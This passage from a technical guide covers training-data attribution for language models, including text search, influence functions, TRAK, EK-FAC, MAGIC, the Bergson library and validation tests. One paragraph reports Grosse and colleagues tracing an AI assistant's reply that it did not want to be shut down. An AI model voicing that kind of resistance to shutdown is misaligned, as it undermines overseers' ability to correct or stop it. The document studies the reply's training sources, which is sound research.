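However, removing the matching examples won't always work. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that models often keep a behaviour after developers filter out the fine-tuning examples that show it. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers fixed the model's confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts did not.

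A match on a common phrase shows almost nothing about where the content came from. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 to write his conference biography. The biography included false claims that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none of the documents it showed were about Willison, so they could not explain the false claims.

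Counting how often a phrase appears in the training data helps developers avoid attributing a model's output to one document when many contain the same phrase. "University of Washington" appears 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, a public training set, so no single document is a good explanation for a model's use of the name. If a phrase appears only three times, all three documents are worth reading.

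If a search of a complete index finds no match, the exact sequence of tokens isn't in the training data, but the model may have learned the same content from a paraphrase, a translation or a table. A missing highlight in OLMoTrace is even weaker evidence that the text is absent, because step 2 discards most matching spans. To check a particular sentence, a developer should search for it directly in infini-gram.

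### Memorization, copyright and test contamination

To find out whether a model memorized a passage found in its training data, a developer has to test the model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, describe the usual method. The developer gives the model the first 50 tokens of the passage, has it choose the most probable token at each step, and checks whether the next 50 tokens it generates match the passage exactly. Cooper and colleagues found significantly more memorization when they also counted near-exact copies.

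OLMoTrace isn't well suited to finding long copied passages. Its spans can't continue past a full stop, so a copied paragraph appears as several separate highlights. A direct search for the whole paragraph shows whether it comes from a single document.

Copyright cases are about specific works, so a model's average memorization rate is not very informative. A separate study, *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of 200 books various models had memorized. The amount varied enormously by model and book, and in extreme cases a model had memorized an entire book almost word for word. A publisher or developer therefore needs to test the particular book on the particular model. A match or a successful test is evidence of copying, but it does not show whether the copying was lawful.

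Developers can also search the training data for test contamination, which happens when benchmark questions get into the data and inflate a model's score. The best text to search for is a distinctive part of the question. OLMo correctly answered a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of the model's working, a standard calculation ending in 210, in the training data. That line could appear in the solutions to many different problems, so the match doesn't show that the model had seen this one.

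If the question does appear in the training data, the developer should remove it before the next run. Ai2 offers an open-source tool for this called decon. If the model is already trained, the simplest fix is to leave the question out of the score. A word-for-word search won't find reworded questions, so a benchmark with no matches may still need an embedding search.

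## Estimating the influence of training examples

A training example's influence on an output is how much the output would change if the developer removed the example and retrained the model. Text search can't show whether an example had any influence. Developers usually estimate influence from gradients instead of retraining.

### Deriving the estimate

Training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over n examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start by giving one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes:

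(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. The extra term adds ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, so the parameters shift until the gradient of the average loss cancels it. For a small shift Δθ, the gradient of the average loss changes by HΔθ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient changes as each parameter moves. Therefore:

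HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Every example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

parameter change ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z)

The product of this change with the gradient of the test loss gives the effect on the test loss:

test-loss change ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹∇L(z)

To explain an output, a developer uses the loss on that output, given its prompt, as the test loss. A positive result means that removing the example from the training data would make the output less probable.

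### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose the training set is 1, 2 and 9, and the model is a single number, θ. If the loss on an example z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)², then training gives θ = 4, the mean of the three examples. The test point is 2, so the test loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2 and its gradient is 4 − 2 = 2. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so the Hessian H is 1.

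The gradient for each training example is 4 − z. Dividing it by n = 3 gives the estimated change in the mean, and multiplying that by 2 gives the estimated change in test loss. The model is so small that retraining is easy, which gives the true values:

| Example removed | New mean | True change in test loss | Example's gradient | Estimated change in mean | Estimated change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
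| 1 | 5.5 | +4.125 | 3 | +1 | +2 |
| 2 | 5 | +2.5 | 2 | +0.67 | +1.33 |
| 9 | 1.5 | −1.875 | −5 | −1.67 | −3.33 |

The estimates rank the examples correctly from most helpful to most harmful, but they get the sizes of the effects wrong. Removing 9 has the smallest true effect and the largest estimated one, so a developer who sorted the examples by estimated size, ignoring the sign, would wrongly rank 9 first.

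The errors have two causes. Removing one example leaves only two to determine the mean, so it moves 1.5 times as far as the estimate predicts. The estimate also treats the test loss as a straight line when it is a curve. Both errors shrink as the training set grows, because removing one example from a million hardly changes the parameters.

Influence estimates can also be wrong when a developer removes many examples at once. Influence methods usually estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual scores. For the examples 1 and 2, the scores add up to an estimated rise in test loss of 3.33. But removing both leaves only the 9, and the test loss rises by 22.5.

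The training example 1 has more influence than 2, even though 2 is identical to the test point. The model already fits 2 better, so 2 has a smaller gradient and moves the mean less. Koh and Liang also found that influence can differ from similarity in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Some training images of a 7 made the model less sure that a test image was a 7, although a search for similar images would have counted them as support.

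The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss, which is not true of a language model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) say that in neural networks the formula poorly matches the effect of removing an example and retraining. It better approximates how the parameters would respond to a change in one example's weight while staying near their trained values. They therefore expect it to miss larger changes, such as an example's role in forming a new circuit.

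### Gradient similarity and TRAK

Even GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is too large for the formula as written. Its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries. One example's gradient takes up about 500 MB at 4 bytes per number, so storing the gradients of 100,000 examples would take 50 TB. Every practical method avoids storing the full Hessian, the full set of gradients, or both.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and scores each example by the dot product of its gradient with the output's gradient. A related method, TracIn, adds up these dot products over several training checkpoints. Both can rank examples in the wrong order when the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 in a model's first parameter and 1 in its second, and the output's gradient is (1, 1). An example with gradient (3, 0) has a dot product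 of 3, and one with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. Dividing by the curvature changes the scores to 0.3 and 1, which reverses the ranking. The rest of the training data constrains the first parameter tightly, so removing the first example would barely change it.

TRAK includes an estimate of the curvature and reduces the storage by shrinking the gradients. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

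1. Treat the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. The gradients of the output then provide an estimate of the curvature.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from millions of numbers to k numbers. With a large enough k, the dot products between shortened gradients stay close to the originals.
3. Apply a standard formula for leaving one example out of a linear model.

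In its simplified form, the score is:

score of example i = (slope of the loss at i) × φ(new)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ

Here, φ is a shortened gradient and Φ is the table of shortened gradients for the whole training set. ΦᵀΦ has only k² entries, so inverting it is practical. With k = 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, Φ takes up about 8 GB for a million examples.

The full formula also divides by a term that corrects for the missing example. In the three-number example, the simplified formula gives a change of 1 in the mean when 1 is removed, and the correction raises this to 1.5, the true value. The correction matters much less with a large training set, and Park and colleagues found that dropping it had little effect.

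For GPT-2 small and k = 4,096, the random matrix would take up about 2 TB, so TRAK's software regenerates it in pieces as needed. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) reports that this takes longer as k grows, so a more accurate projection is also slower.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked out how much error each step adds in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. The leave-one-out formula adds little, but the linear approximation and the projection can both add a lot. TRAK's exact ranking can therefore differ considerably from the true one, although examples with much more influence than others still get much higher scores. The main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which is rare when developers fine-tune a language model. Even so, it is sensible to treat TRAK's top results as a group of candidates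 rather than rely on their order.

TRAK can also average its scores over several models trained on the same data, which reduces the noise from random starting values. A developer who has only one model gets noisier scores unless they train more.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the gradients at full size and simplifies the Hessian. It treats each weight matrix separately. At a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the product of two lists: the matrix's input, a, and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, δ. EK-FAC uses this structure as follows:

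1. Run training text through the model and record a and δ for each matrix.
2. Compute two small tables, A and S, which describe how the entries of a vary together and how the entries of δ vary together.
3. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of A and S, and measure how much the actual gradients vary along each pair of directions. These measurements are the corrected eigenvalues.
4. Rewrite the output's gradient in terms of those directions, divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus a small constant λ, and convert it back.
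5. Take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

The first MLP matrix in each layer of GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, or about 2.4 million weights. The part of the Hessian for these weights would have 5.6 trillion entries, while A and S together have about 10 million. That is still four times as many numbers as the matrix has, so EK-FAC needs much more memory than running the model does.

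Step 5 is usually the slowest for a large training set because it computes a gradient for every example. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation by scoring dozens of outputs in the same pass, analyzing only the MLPs and, for some outputs, using a keyword filter to choose which training texts to score. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest model in earlier influence work, but they could search only a fraction of the pretraining data.

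Leaving the attention layers out of the influence calculation reduces accuracy somewhat. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this on a model with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLPs and attention layers. Preparing EK-FAC took a little over an hour either way. Pairwise scoring took 3.6 seconds with the attention layers and 2.6 seconds without them. The scores without them were still useful.

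One output that Grosse and colleagues traced was an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew to stay. Another top text was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. A search for the reply's wording would have missed both. However, the reply came from a fine-tuned model, and Grosse and colleagues calculated influence on pretrained models, so the scores do not cover anything the assistant learned from fine-tuning.

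### LoGra and TrackStar

LoGra uses the same structure as EK-FAC to make random projection take less computation and memory. It shortens a and δ separately and multiplies the results, so it never builds a matrix's full gradient. For the GPT-2 matrix above, shortening a and δ to 64 numbers each gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers and needs two random matrices with about 246,000 entries in total. Shortening the full gradient to 4,096 numbers would need a random matrix with 9.7 billion entries.

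*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as many examples per second as methods that require more computation, and used as little as a fifth of the GPU memory. The tests used Llama3-8B-Instruct and a dataset of a billion tokens.

Once the gradients are stored, the slow part is reading them from disk. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed LoGra on GPT-2 small with 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples. LoGra took 211 seconds, 204 of them spent loading gradients. LoRIF stores each 64 × 64 gradient table as the product of two lists of 64 numbers, which takes 32 times less space, and also compresses the estimate of the curvature. With LoRIF, the same queries took about 7 seconds. Compression loses some detail, but the saved space lets a developer use larger projections, which improve accuracy. The largest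 model tested had 70 billion parameters, and that test used 3.8 million training examples.

TrackStar also projects gradients on both sides. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, designed it for pretraining data and used it to search more than 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, without filtering the data first. They added three adjustments:

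- They rescale each gradient using the optimizer's saved state, because the optimizer also rescales gradients during training.
- They adapt the curvature estimate to the task, so that anything all the queries have in common, such as the format of a question, counts for less.
- They scale every gradient to the same length, so examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate the results.

### SOURCE and MAGIC

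The methods described so far can work from the final model alone, so they can't account for when the model saw each example. SOURCE uses several checkpoints saved during training. It divides training into a few segments, treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one, and works from the last segment to the first. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

The developer has to save the right files during training. For a SOURCE experiment with GPT-2, EleutherAI's *GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2 with checkpoints and optimizer state* provides seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 1,746, with the full optimizer state. At 32-bit precision, the parameters and optimizer state of GPT-2 small take up about 1.5 GB per checkpoint. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they would take up about 96 GB.

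MAGIC differentiates through the whole of training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight, initially 1, and calculate how the loss on one output would change if each weight changed slightly:

1. Train the model with a fixed starting point and data order, and save enough states to reconstruct every step.
2. Compute the gradient of the output's loss with respect to the final parameters.
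3. Go back one step. Calculate how much the weight of each example in that batch affected the loss through this step, then update the gradient so that it applies to the parameters before the step.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

With plain gradient descent, a training example's contribution at one step is minus the learning rate times the dot product of the example's own gradient and the output's gradient, carried back from the end of training to that step. TracIn is similar but computes the output's gradient directly at each checkpoint, so it leaves out how later training changed the effect of an earlier step.

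MAGIC calculates the derivative exactly, but using that derivative to predict the effect of removing examples is still an approximation. For the three numbers, if training ran to convergence, MAGIC would predict the same changes of +2, +1.33 and −3.33. For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom found that its predictions were nearly perfect when they removed 1% of the data and less accurate when they removed 20%.

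Retraining with a new random seed gives a somewhat different model even on the same data, and most methods estimate the average effect of a change in the training data over such runs. MAGIC estimates how the change would have affected one particular model, with the same seed and data order, which is usually what a developer investigating a fault wants to know.

### Working backwards from the output

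The influence formula is symmetric, so swapping the training example and the output gives the same score. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* to avoid computing a separate gradient for each training example at query time. They train one copy of the model to make the output more likely and another to make it less likely, then rank the training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

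The method takes a few training steps and two ordinary passes over the training data for each output. Berdoz and colleagues tested it only on GPT-2-sized models. They rank training examples by the absolute difference, so the list does not separate examples that supported the output from those that worked against it.

### What each method costs and needs

All of these methods need the model's weights and the training data.

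| Method | Other access needed | Main computation | Main storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | None | One gradient per training example | Gradients, if the developer keeps them |
| TRAK | Preferably several trained models | One gradient per example for each model | k numbers per example for each model |
| EK-FAC | None | Fitting the curvature, then one gradient per example for each batch of queries | Curvature tables several times larger than the model |
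| LoGra | None | One gradient per example | Projected gradients |
| TrackStar | Preferably the optimizer state | One gradient per example | Projected gradients |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | Curvature and gradients for each segment of training | Checkpoints and curvature tables |
| MAGIC | Ability to repeat the training run exactly | 3 to 5 training runs per query | Saved training states |

Bergson's documentation estimates that EK-FAC and TrackStar use about as much computation as one or two training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom, however, found that for a single query to a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one GPU, while EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower. These figures depend heavily on the model, the settings and the software, so a developer should time a method on a small part of the data before choosing it.

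The number of queries matters as much as the compute each one takes. Tracing 100 outputs separately with MAGIC would take 300 to 500 training runs. With a store of projected gradients, the developer can run the hundredth query with almost as little compute as the first. If the 100 outputs all show the same fault, the developer can average their losses and treat them as one query.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) recommend using the method closest to MAGIC that the available compute allows, because in their tests it predicted the results of retraining far better than methods that need less compute did. For models such as Llama and Qwen, which were released with only the final checkpoint, developers can apply MAGIC and SOURCE to their own fine-tuning but not to the original pretraining. Fine-tuning with LoRA greatly reduces the compute needed for attribution, because gradients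 are needed only for the small set of weights that LoRA adds.

### Choosing a library

| Library | Main methods | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson 2.4 | MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC, TrackStar, TRAK, gradient similarity | Large language models and repeated queries |
| dattri | EK-FAC, TRAK, TracIn, LoGra, DataInf, Shapley-based methods | Comparing many methods on small models |
| Kronfluence | K-FAC, EK-FAC, gradient similarity | EK-FAC on models of up to about 14 billion parameters |
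| LogIX | LoGra | Adding attribution to existing training code |
| LLM Attributor | DataInf, TracIn | Exploring results in a notebook |

K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. DataInf approximates the inverse Hessian with a simple formula designed for LoRA fine-tuning. Shapley-based methods average an example's effect over many subsets of the data.

Quirke and colleagues, who develop Bergson, tested how large a model three of the libraries could handle on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. With gradient similarity, Bergson handled models of up to 72 billion parameters, Kronfluence 32 billion and dattri 1.5 billion. With EK-FAC, Bergson and Kronfluence both reached 14 billion, and dattri reached 0.77 billion after a patch. The test dates from June 2026, so newer versions of the other libraries may do better.

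Bergson is probably the best starting point for a language model, but, as noted under its *Limitations*, it does not cover the experts in mixture-of-experts models that store them as fused parameters. These experts hold most of such a model's parameters, so the scores could miss much of what a training example changed. dattri supports fused experts.

LLM Attributor has fewer methods but displays the results best. *LLM ATTRIBUTOR* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the tool on a fine-tuned model whose output often attributed the 2023 Hawaii wildfires to directed-energy weapons. The developer selects the words "directed-energy weapons" in the output, and the tool lists the training examples with the highest and lowest scores. The highest-scoring example was a social media post spreading the conspiracy theory. The developer can also change the answer to "dry weather" and compare the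 two lists side by side. A histogram shows whether a few examples stand out from the rest of the data.

Lee and colleagues had to modify DataInf because the order of the training data distorted its scores. They shuffle the data, save a checkpoint after each pass and calculate the scores from several checkpoints. Developers who want to use this method need to set up the shuffling and checkpoints before fine-tuning.

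### A small run with Bergson

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Bergson 2.4 in October 2026. The example in EleutherAI's *Bergson* uses Pythia-14m, a 14-million-parameter model, and 10,000 documents from the Pile, the collection that Pythia models learned from. The first command installs the library, the second builds an index of gradients and the third searches it:

```
pip install bergson

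bergson build runs/pile-index --projection_dim 16 \
  --token_batch_size 4096 --dataset NeelNanda/pile-10k \
  --model EleutherAI/pythia-14m --truncation

bergson query --unit_norm --index runs/pile-index
```

To build the index, Bergson runs each document through the model, computes the gradient of the document's loss, and projects the gradient for each weight matrix down to 16 × 16 = 256 numbers. Pythia-14m has six layers with four of these matrices each, so Bergson stores about 6,000 numbers per document, and the whole index takes up about 250 MB. According to Bergson's *Pipeline Concepts*, the output folder contains the gradients, the settings, and a dataset with each document's loss.

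To use their own data, developers replace the dataset name with the path to a CSV or JSONL file. According to Bergson's *Gradient Collection*, the library uses a column called `text` unless the developer names another one.

The query command prompts the user for a piece of text. Bergson computes the text's gradient, projects it in the same way and compares it with every gradient in the index. With `--unit_norm`, the score is the cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' lengths. By default, Bergson prints the five documents with the highest scores and the five with the lowest, and can also save them to a CSV file.

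A developer can read the list in this order:

- Check whether the top scores stand out. If the top document scores 0.42 and the next ones about 0.10, it is worth investigating on its own. If hundreds of documents score about 0.10, no single one is a good explanation. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many texts.
- Read the top documents for what they could have taught the model. Chang and colleagues found that many influential documents state the fact in the output, while others only make a common name or a type of answer more likely.
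- Read the lowest-scoring documents too. Training on them should make the text less likely, so they may contain a correction or a conflicting answer.

The query command includes every token the developer enters in the loss. If the text is a long question with a short answer, most of the gradient may come from the question. In Python, the developer can exclude the question from the loss by setting its tokens' labels to −100, which Hugging Face models ignore.

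This run uses gradient similarity, so it is mainly useful for learning the workflow. The `bergson trackstar` and `bergson ekfac` commands run stronger methods. For a one-off question about a large dataset, `bergson score` compares each training gradient with the query and then discards the gradient. This takes little disk space, but the next query requires another pass over the dataset. Developers who know in advance that they will want the gradients can save them during fine-tuning, which slows it by about 17%.

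Some faults, such as flattery, have no single wording to trace. For these, the developer can generate several answers to a prompt, have another model score how strongly each one shows the fault, and give Bergson the answers and scores. Bergson then weights each answer's gradient by how far its score is from the group's average, so the query represents the behaviour rather than one sentence.

The query command gives its highest scores to examples that support the text, but MAGIC gives such examples its most negative scores, because its scores show how the loss changes when an example gets more weight. A developer who moves on to MAGIC and overlooks this difference could delete the examples that were suppressing a fault.

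### Settings that distort the ranking

**Damping.** EK-FAC adds a constant λ, called damping, to each eigenvalue. Without it, directions with almost no curvature can dominate the scores. Suppose one example's gradient has a product of 1 with the output's gradient in a direction with curvature 1, and another has a product of 0.01 in a direction with curvature 0.001. Dividing by curvature gives scores of 1 and 10, so the second example ranks higher because of a direction that the data hardly determines. With λ = 0.1, the scores become 0.91 and 0.10. If λ is very large, differences in curvature have little effect and the method reduces to gradient similarity.

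Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. According to Bergson's documentation, a poor choice can noticeably reduce accuracy in very small models, but the effect is less obvious in models the size of GPT-2 or larger. A developer can try a few values and be suspicious of any example that ranks at the top with only one of them.

Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size. If one parameter's gradients are usually about 10 and another's about 0.1, Adam changes both parameters by similar amounts, but the first contributes about 10,000 times as much to a dot product of raw gradients. TrackStar can correct for this mismatch if it has Adam's saved state, but open-weight releases rarely include it.

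Bergson leaves this correction off unless the developer sets `optimizer_state` to the location of the saved file. To use it, developers who fine-tune a model need to keep `optimizer.pt` along with the weights. Without the file, a run can still finish and return a ranking that looks normal.

Bergson's default settings sum the loss over all the tokens in a document, so long documents tend to have larger gradients. A 2,000-token page on a related topic can then outrank a 50-token example that contains the exact error. Scaling every gradient to the same length fixes this but also removes real differences. In the example with three training numbers, it would turn the gradients 3, 2 and −5 into 1, 1 and −1, so the training numbers 1 and 2 would tie.

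Splitting the data into equal-length pieces with the `chunk_length` setting avoids much of this problem, although a piece may contain the end of one document and the start of the next. Bergson can also score individual tokens to show which part of a long document mattered. The `--truncation` option in the example run cuts off the end of long documents, so any influential passage there is missing from the index.

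MAGIC works only if small changes to the examples' weights have a predictable effect on the trained model. Doubling a tiny change in weight, for example, should roughly double the change in the output. Training that behaves this way is called metasmooth, but many standard training setups lack this property, especially in the early steps of pretraining. In those cases, the derivative of the output with respect to an example's weight can be exactly right and still be useless for predicting the effect of removing that example.

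Developers can run `bergson metasmoothness` to check a training setup before starting a full MAGIC run. If the result is poor, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and starting the MAGIC run from that model. MAGIC then can't measure the influence of any data the model saw during those steps. Fine-tuning needs this workaround less often because it starts from a model that is already trained.

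## Checking influence scores before acting on them

Every influence method ranks training examples, and a wrong ranking can look as convincing as a right one. To check a ranking, developers change the training data, retrain the model and see whether its outputs change as the scores predicted. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the scores of the whole training set, while the removal test covers only the top-ranked examples.

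### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced LDS along with TRAK. It takes five steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, often with half of the examples in each.
2. Train a model on each subset, usually several times with different random seeds, and average its loss on the output.
3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
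4. Rank the subsets by predicted result and by measured result, and compute the rank correlation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other outputs, using the same trained models, and average the correlations.

If there are M subsets and no ties, the correlation for one output is:

LDS = 1 − 6 Σ d² ÷ (M × (M² − 1))

Here, d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. If four subsets have predicted ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and measured ranks of 1, 3, 2 and 4, the sum of d² is 2 and the LDS is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. A perfect method has an LDS of 1, and random influence scores have an average LDS of 0.

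LDS checks the order of the effects but not their size, so the estimates for the three-number model in the previous section would get a perfect score despite their errors.

The third step also assumes that the effects of different examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of training data, where the model succeeds only if it is trained on group 1 or 2 and also on group 3 or 4. The groups are equally important, so they should all get the same score, and adding the scores predicts the same result for any two groups. But training on groups 1 and 3 works, while training on groups 1 and 2 fails. This could happen if an answer requires two facts, one stated in both groups 1 and 2 and the other in both groups 3 and 4.

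Retraining takes most of the compute. With 100 subsets and five seeds, a developer has to train 500 models. Developers can use the same models to test any number of attribution methods, so EleutherAI has published retraining results for GPT-2 that others can reuse.

Retraining noise makes every method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with R seeds per subset:

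measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

λ is the variation between seeds divided by the variation between subsets, both measured as variances. The formula applies to ordinary correlations and is a good approximation for LDS. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, λ was about 0.39, so a true score of 0.50 would come out at 0.42 with one seed and 0.48 with five. For a small image classifier, λ was 3.43, and the same true score would come out at 0.24 and 0.39.

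Vary and colleagues use as few as two seeds per subset to estimate the noise and then correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. They also correct for the bias in LDS that comes from using few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score for the image classifier as 96 did without it.

### Removing the top examples

In a removal test, a developer deletes the highest-ranked examples, retrains the model and measures how much the loss on the output rises. Deleting the same number of random examples provides a baseline.

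Quirke and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and published the results with Bergson's October 2026 release. The last two columns show how much more the loss rose than it did after random removal.

| Method | LDS | Removing the top 1% of examples | Removing the top 1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.931 | 0.100 | 1.375 |
| EK-FAC with ASTRA | 0.685 | 0.077 | 1.014 |
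| SOURCE | 0.473 | 0.071 | 0.908 |
| EK-FAC | 0.454 | 0.070 | 0.863 |
| TrackStar, without optimizer state | 0.276 | 0.045 | 0.492 |
| BM25 | 0.220 | 0.062 | 0.677 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.156 | 0.021 | 0.217 |
| TRAK, eight models | 0.138 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
| Embedding search | 0.132 | 0.049 | 0.008 |

ASTRA improves EK-FAC's estimate through repeated corrections. Fine-tuning had lowered the average loss on held-out text from 3.545 to 3.111, so removing MAGIC's top 1% undid the equivalent of almost a quarter of that improvement.

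BM25 has less than half of EK-FAC's LDS but does almost as well in the removal test, which removes the top 1% of examples. Their 95% confidence intervals in that test overlap, at 0.048 to 0.076 for BM25 and 0.058 to 0.082 for EK-FAC. TrackStar has a higher LDS than BM25 but does worse in the removal test, although it might do better with the optimizer's saved state.

The two tests disagree because they depend on different parts of the ranking. Suppose a method correctly identifies the 50 most influential examples out of 5,000 and scores the rest zero. It would do very well in a removal test. But each random half of the data contains about 25 of those 50. If influence is spread over many texts, the halves differ mainly in examples the method didn't score, so its LDS would be low. BM25 probably has a similar weakness. Texts that share rare words with an output often help the model predict those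 words, but BM25 can't distinguish between texts that share none, or identify examples that made the output less likely.

The removal test is therefore more relevant to a developer who plans to delete a few examples, while LDS matters more for reweighting a whole dataset.

Embedding search found useful documents, but the token column shows that removing its top tokens had almost no effect, probably because an embedding summarizes a passage without showing which words mattered. Removing MAGIC's top tokens raised the loss by about three times as much as fine-tuning had lowered it, so the model did worse on these texts than before fine-tuning.

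LDS values from different experiments are not comparable, even for the same model. In June, Quirke and colleagues reported 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.257 for EK-FAC with GPT-2 and WikiText. EleutherAI used the same model and dataset with different training settings and got 0.476 for SOURCE and 0.468 for EK-FAC, a difference well within the margin of error.

### From GPT-2 to larger models

Small models can predict some effects of training data on larger ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. The choice of dataset affected a 57-million-parameter model in much the same way as the largest one, which took 175 times as much compute to train. The 40-million-parameter model predicted these effects poorly on two of the six tests, both question answering.

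These results concern whole datasets. To study individual examples, Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when they calculated the scores on models up to 1,000 times smaller. Using a small model therefore made the scores only slightly less accurate, but they were not very accurate to begin with.

A larger training set can make influence scores less accurate than a larger model does. Chang and colleagues tested how well TRAK finds sentences that state a given fact, using mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. TRAK scored 0.401 when searching 300 wrong sentences per fact, but 0.001 when searching 19.6 million. Much of the drop came from the type of gradient TRAK used and from not scaling gradients to the same length. Bergson's leaderboard is therefore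 useful for choosing a method for a small fine-tuning run, but it is weak evidence of how well a method works on pretraining data.

Bergson's *Evaluation* describes a command, `bergson validate`, that calculates LDS from hundreds of retraining runs. For models too large to retrain that often, `bergson recall` instead tests how well a method finds the supporting documents for invented facts.

Chang and colleagues use another shortcut, called a tail-patch test. They train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved document and measure how much the probability of the answer rises. Berdoz and colleagues checked a version of this test by retraining small models without the top 0.1% to 0.6% of examples. They concluded that it was a meaningful substitute for retraining, but they used only four outputs. The test also measures the effect of training on a document again, which may be much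 smaller than the effect the first time.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most raise its probability. Chang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model prompts about 5,415 facts and retrieved ten Wikipedia sentences for each:

| Sentences | MRR for finding the fact | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Known to state the fact | Not applicable | 0.52% |
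| Retrieved by BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Retrieved by TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |

TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding sentences that stated the fact, but the sentences it found had more than twice as much effect as BM25's. They also had more effect than sentences known to state the fact.

Names explain some of the difference. The model correctly completed a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", but the document TrackStar ranked highest was about a different man named Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the Ethiopian name.

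TrackStar's top results stated the fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on more text. This suggests that better models rely more on text that supports the answer, but the two kinds of document still differed clearly in the largest model.

A developer who needs a source to cite or correct should therefore start with BM25, and one who wants to change the model's answer should start with influence scores. It also helps to check whether the retrieved text supports an answer marked wrong. Chang and colleagues found supporting text for 28.5% of these answers, and many of the supported answers were correct. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor when the expected answer was "comedian".

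Fact tracing also becomes harder when the data contains repeated or distracting documents, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). Scoring each document by its highest-scoring tokens helped.

### Whether methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. For each combination of task and model, Schoenegger and Roth scored 1,000 random training documents and compared the rankings.

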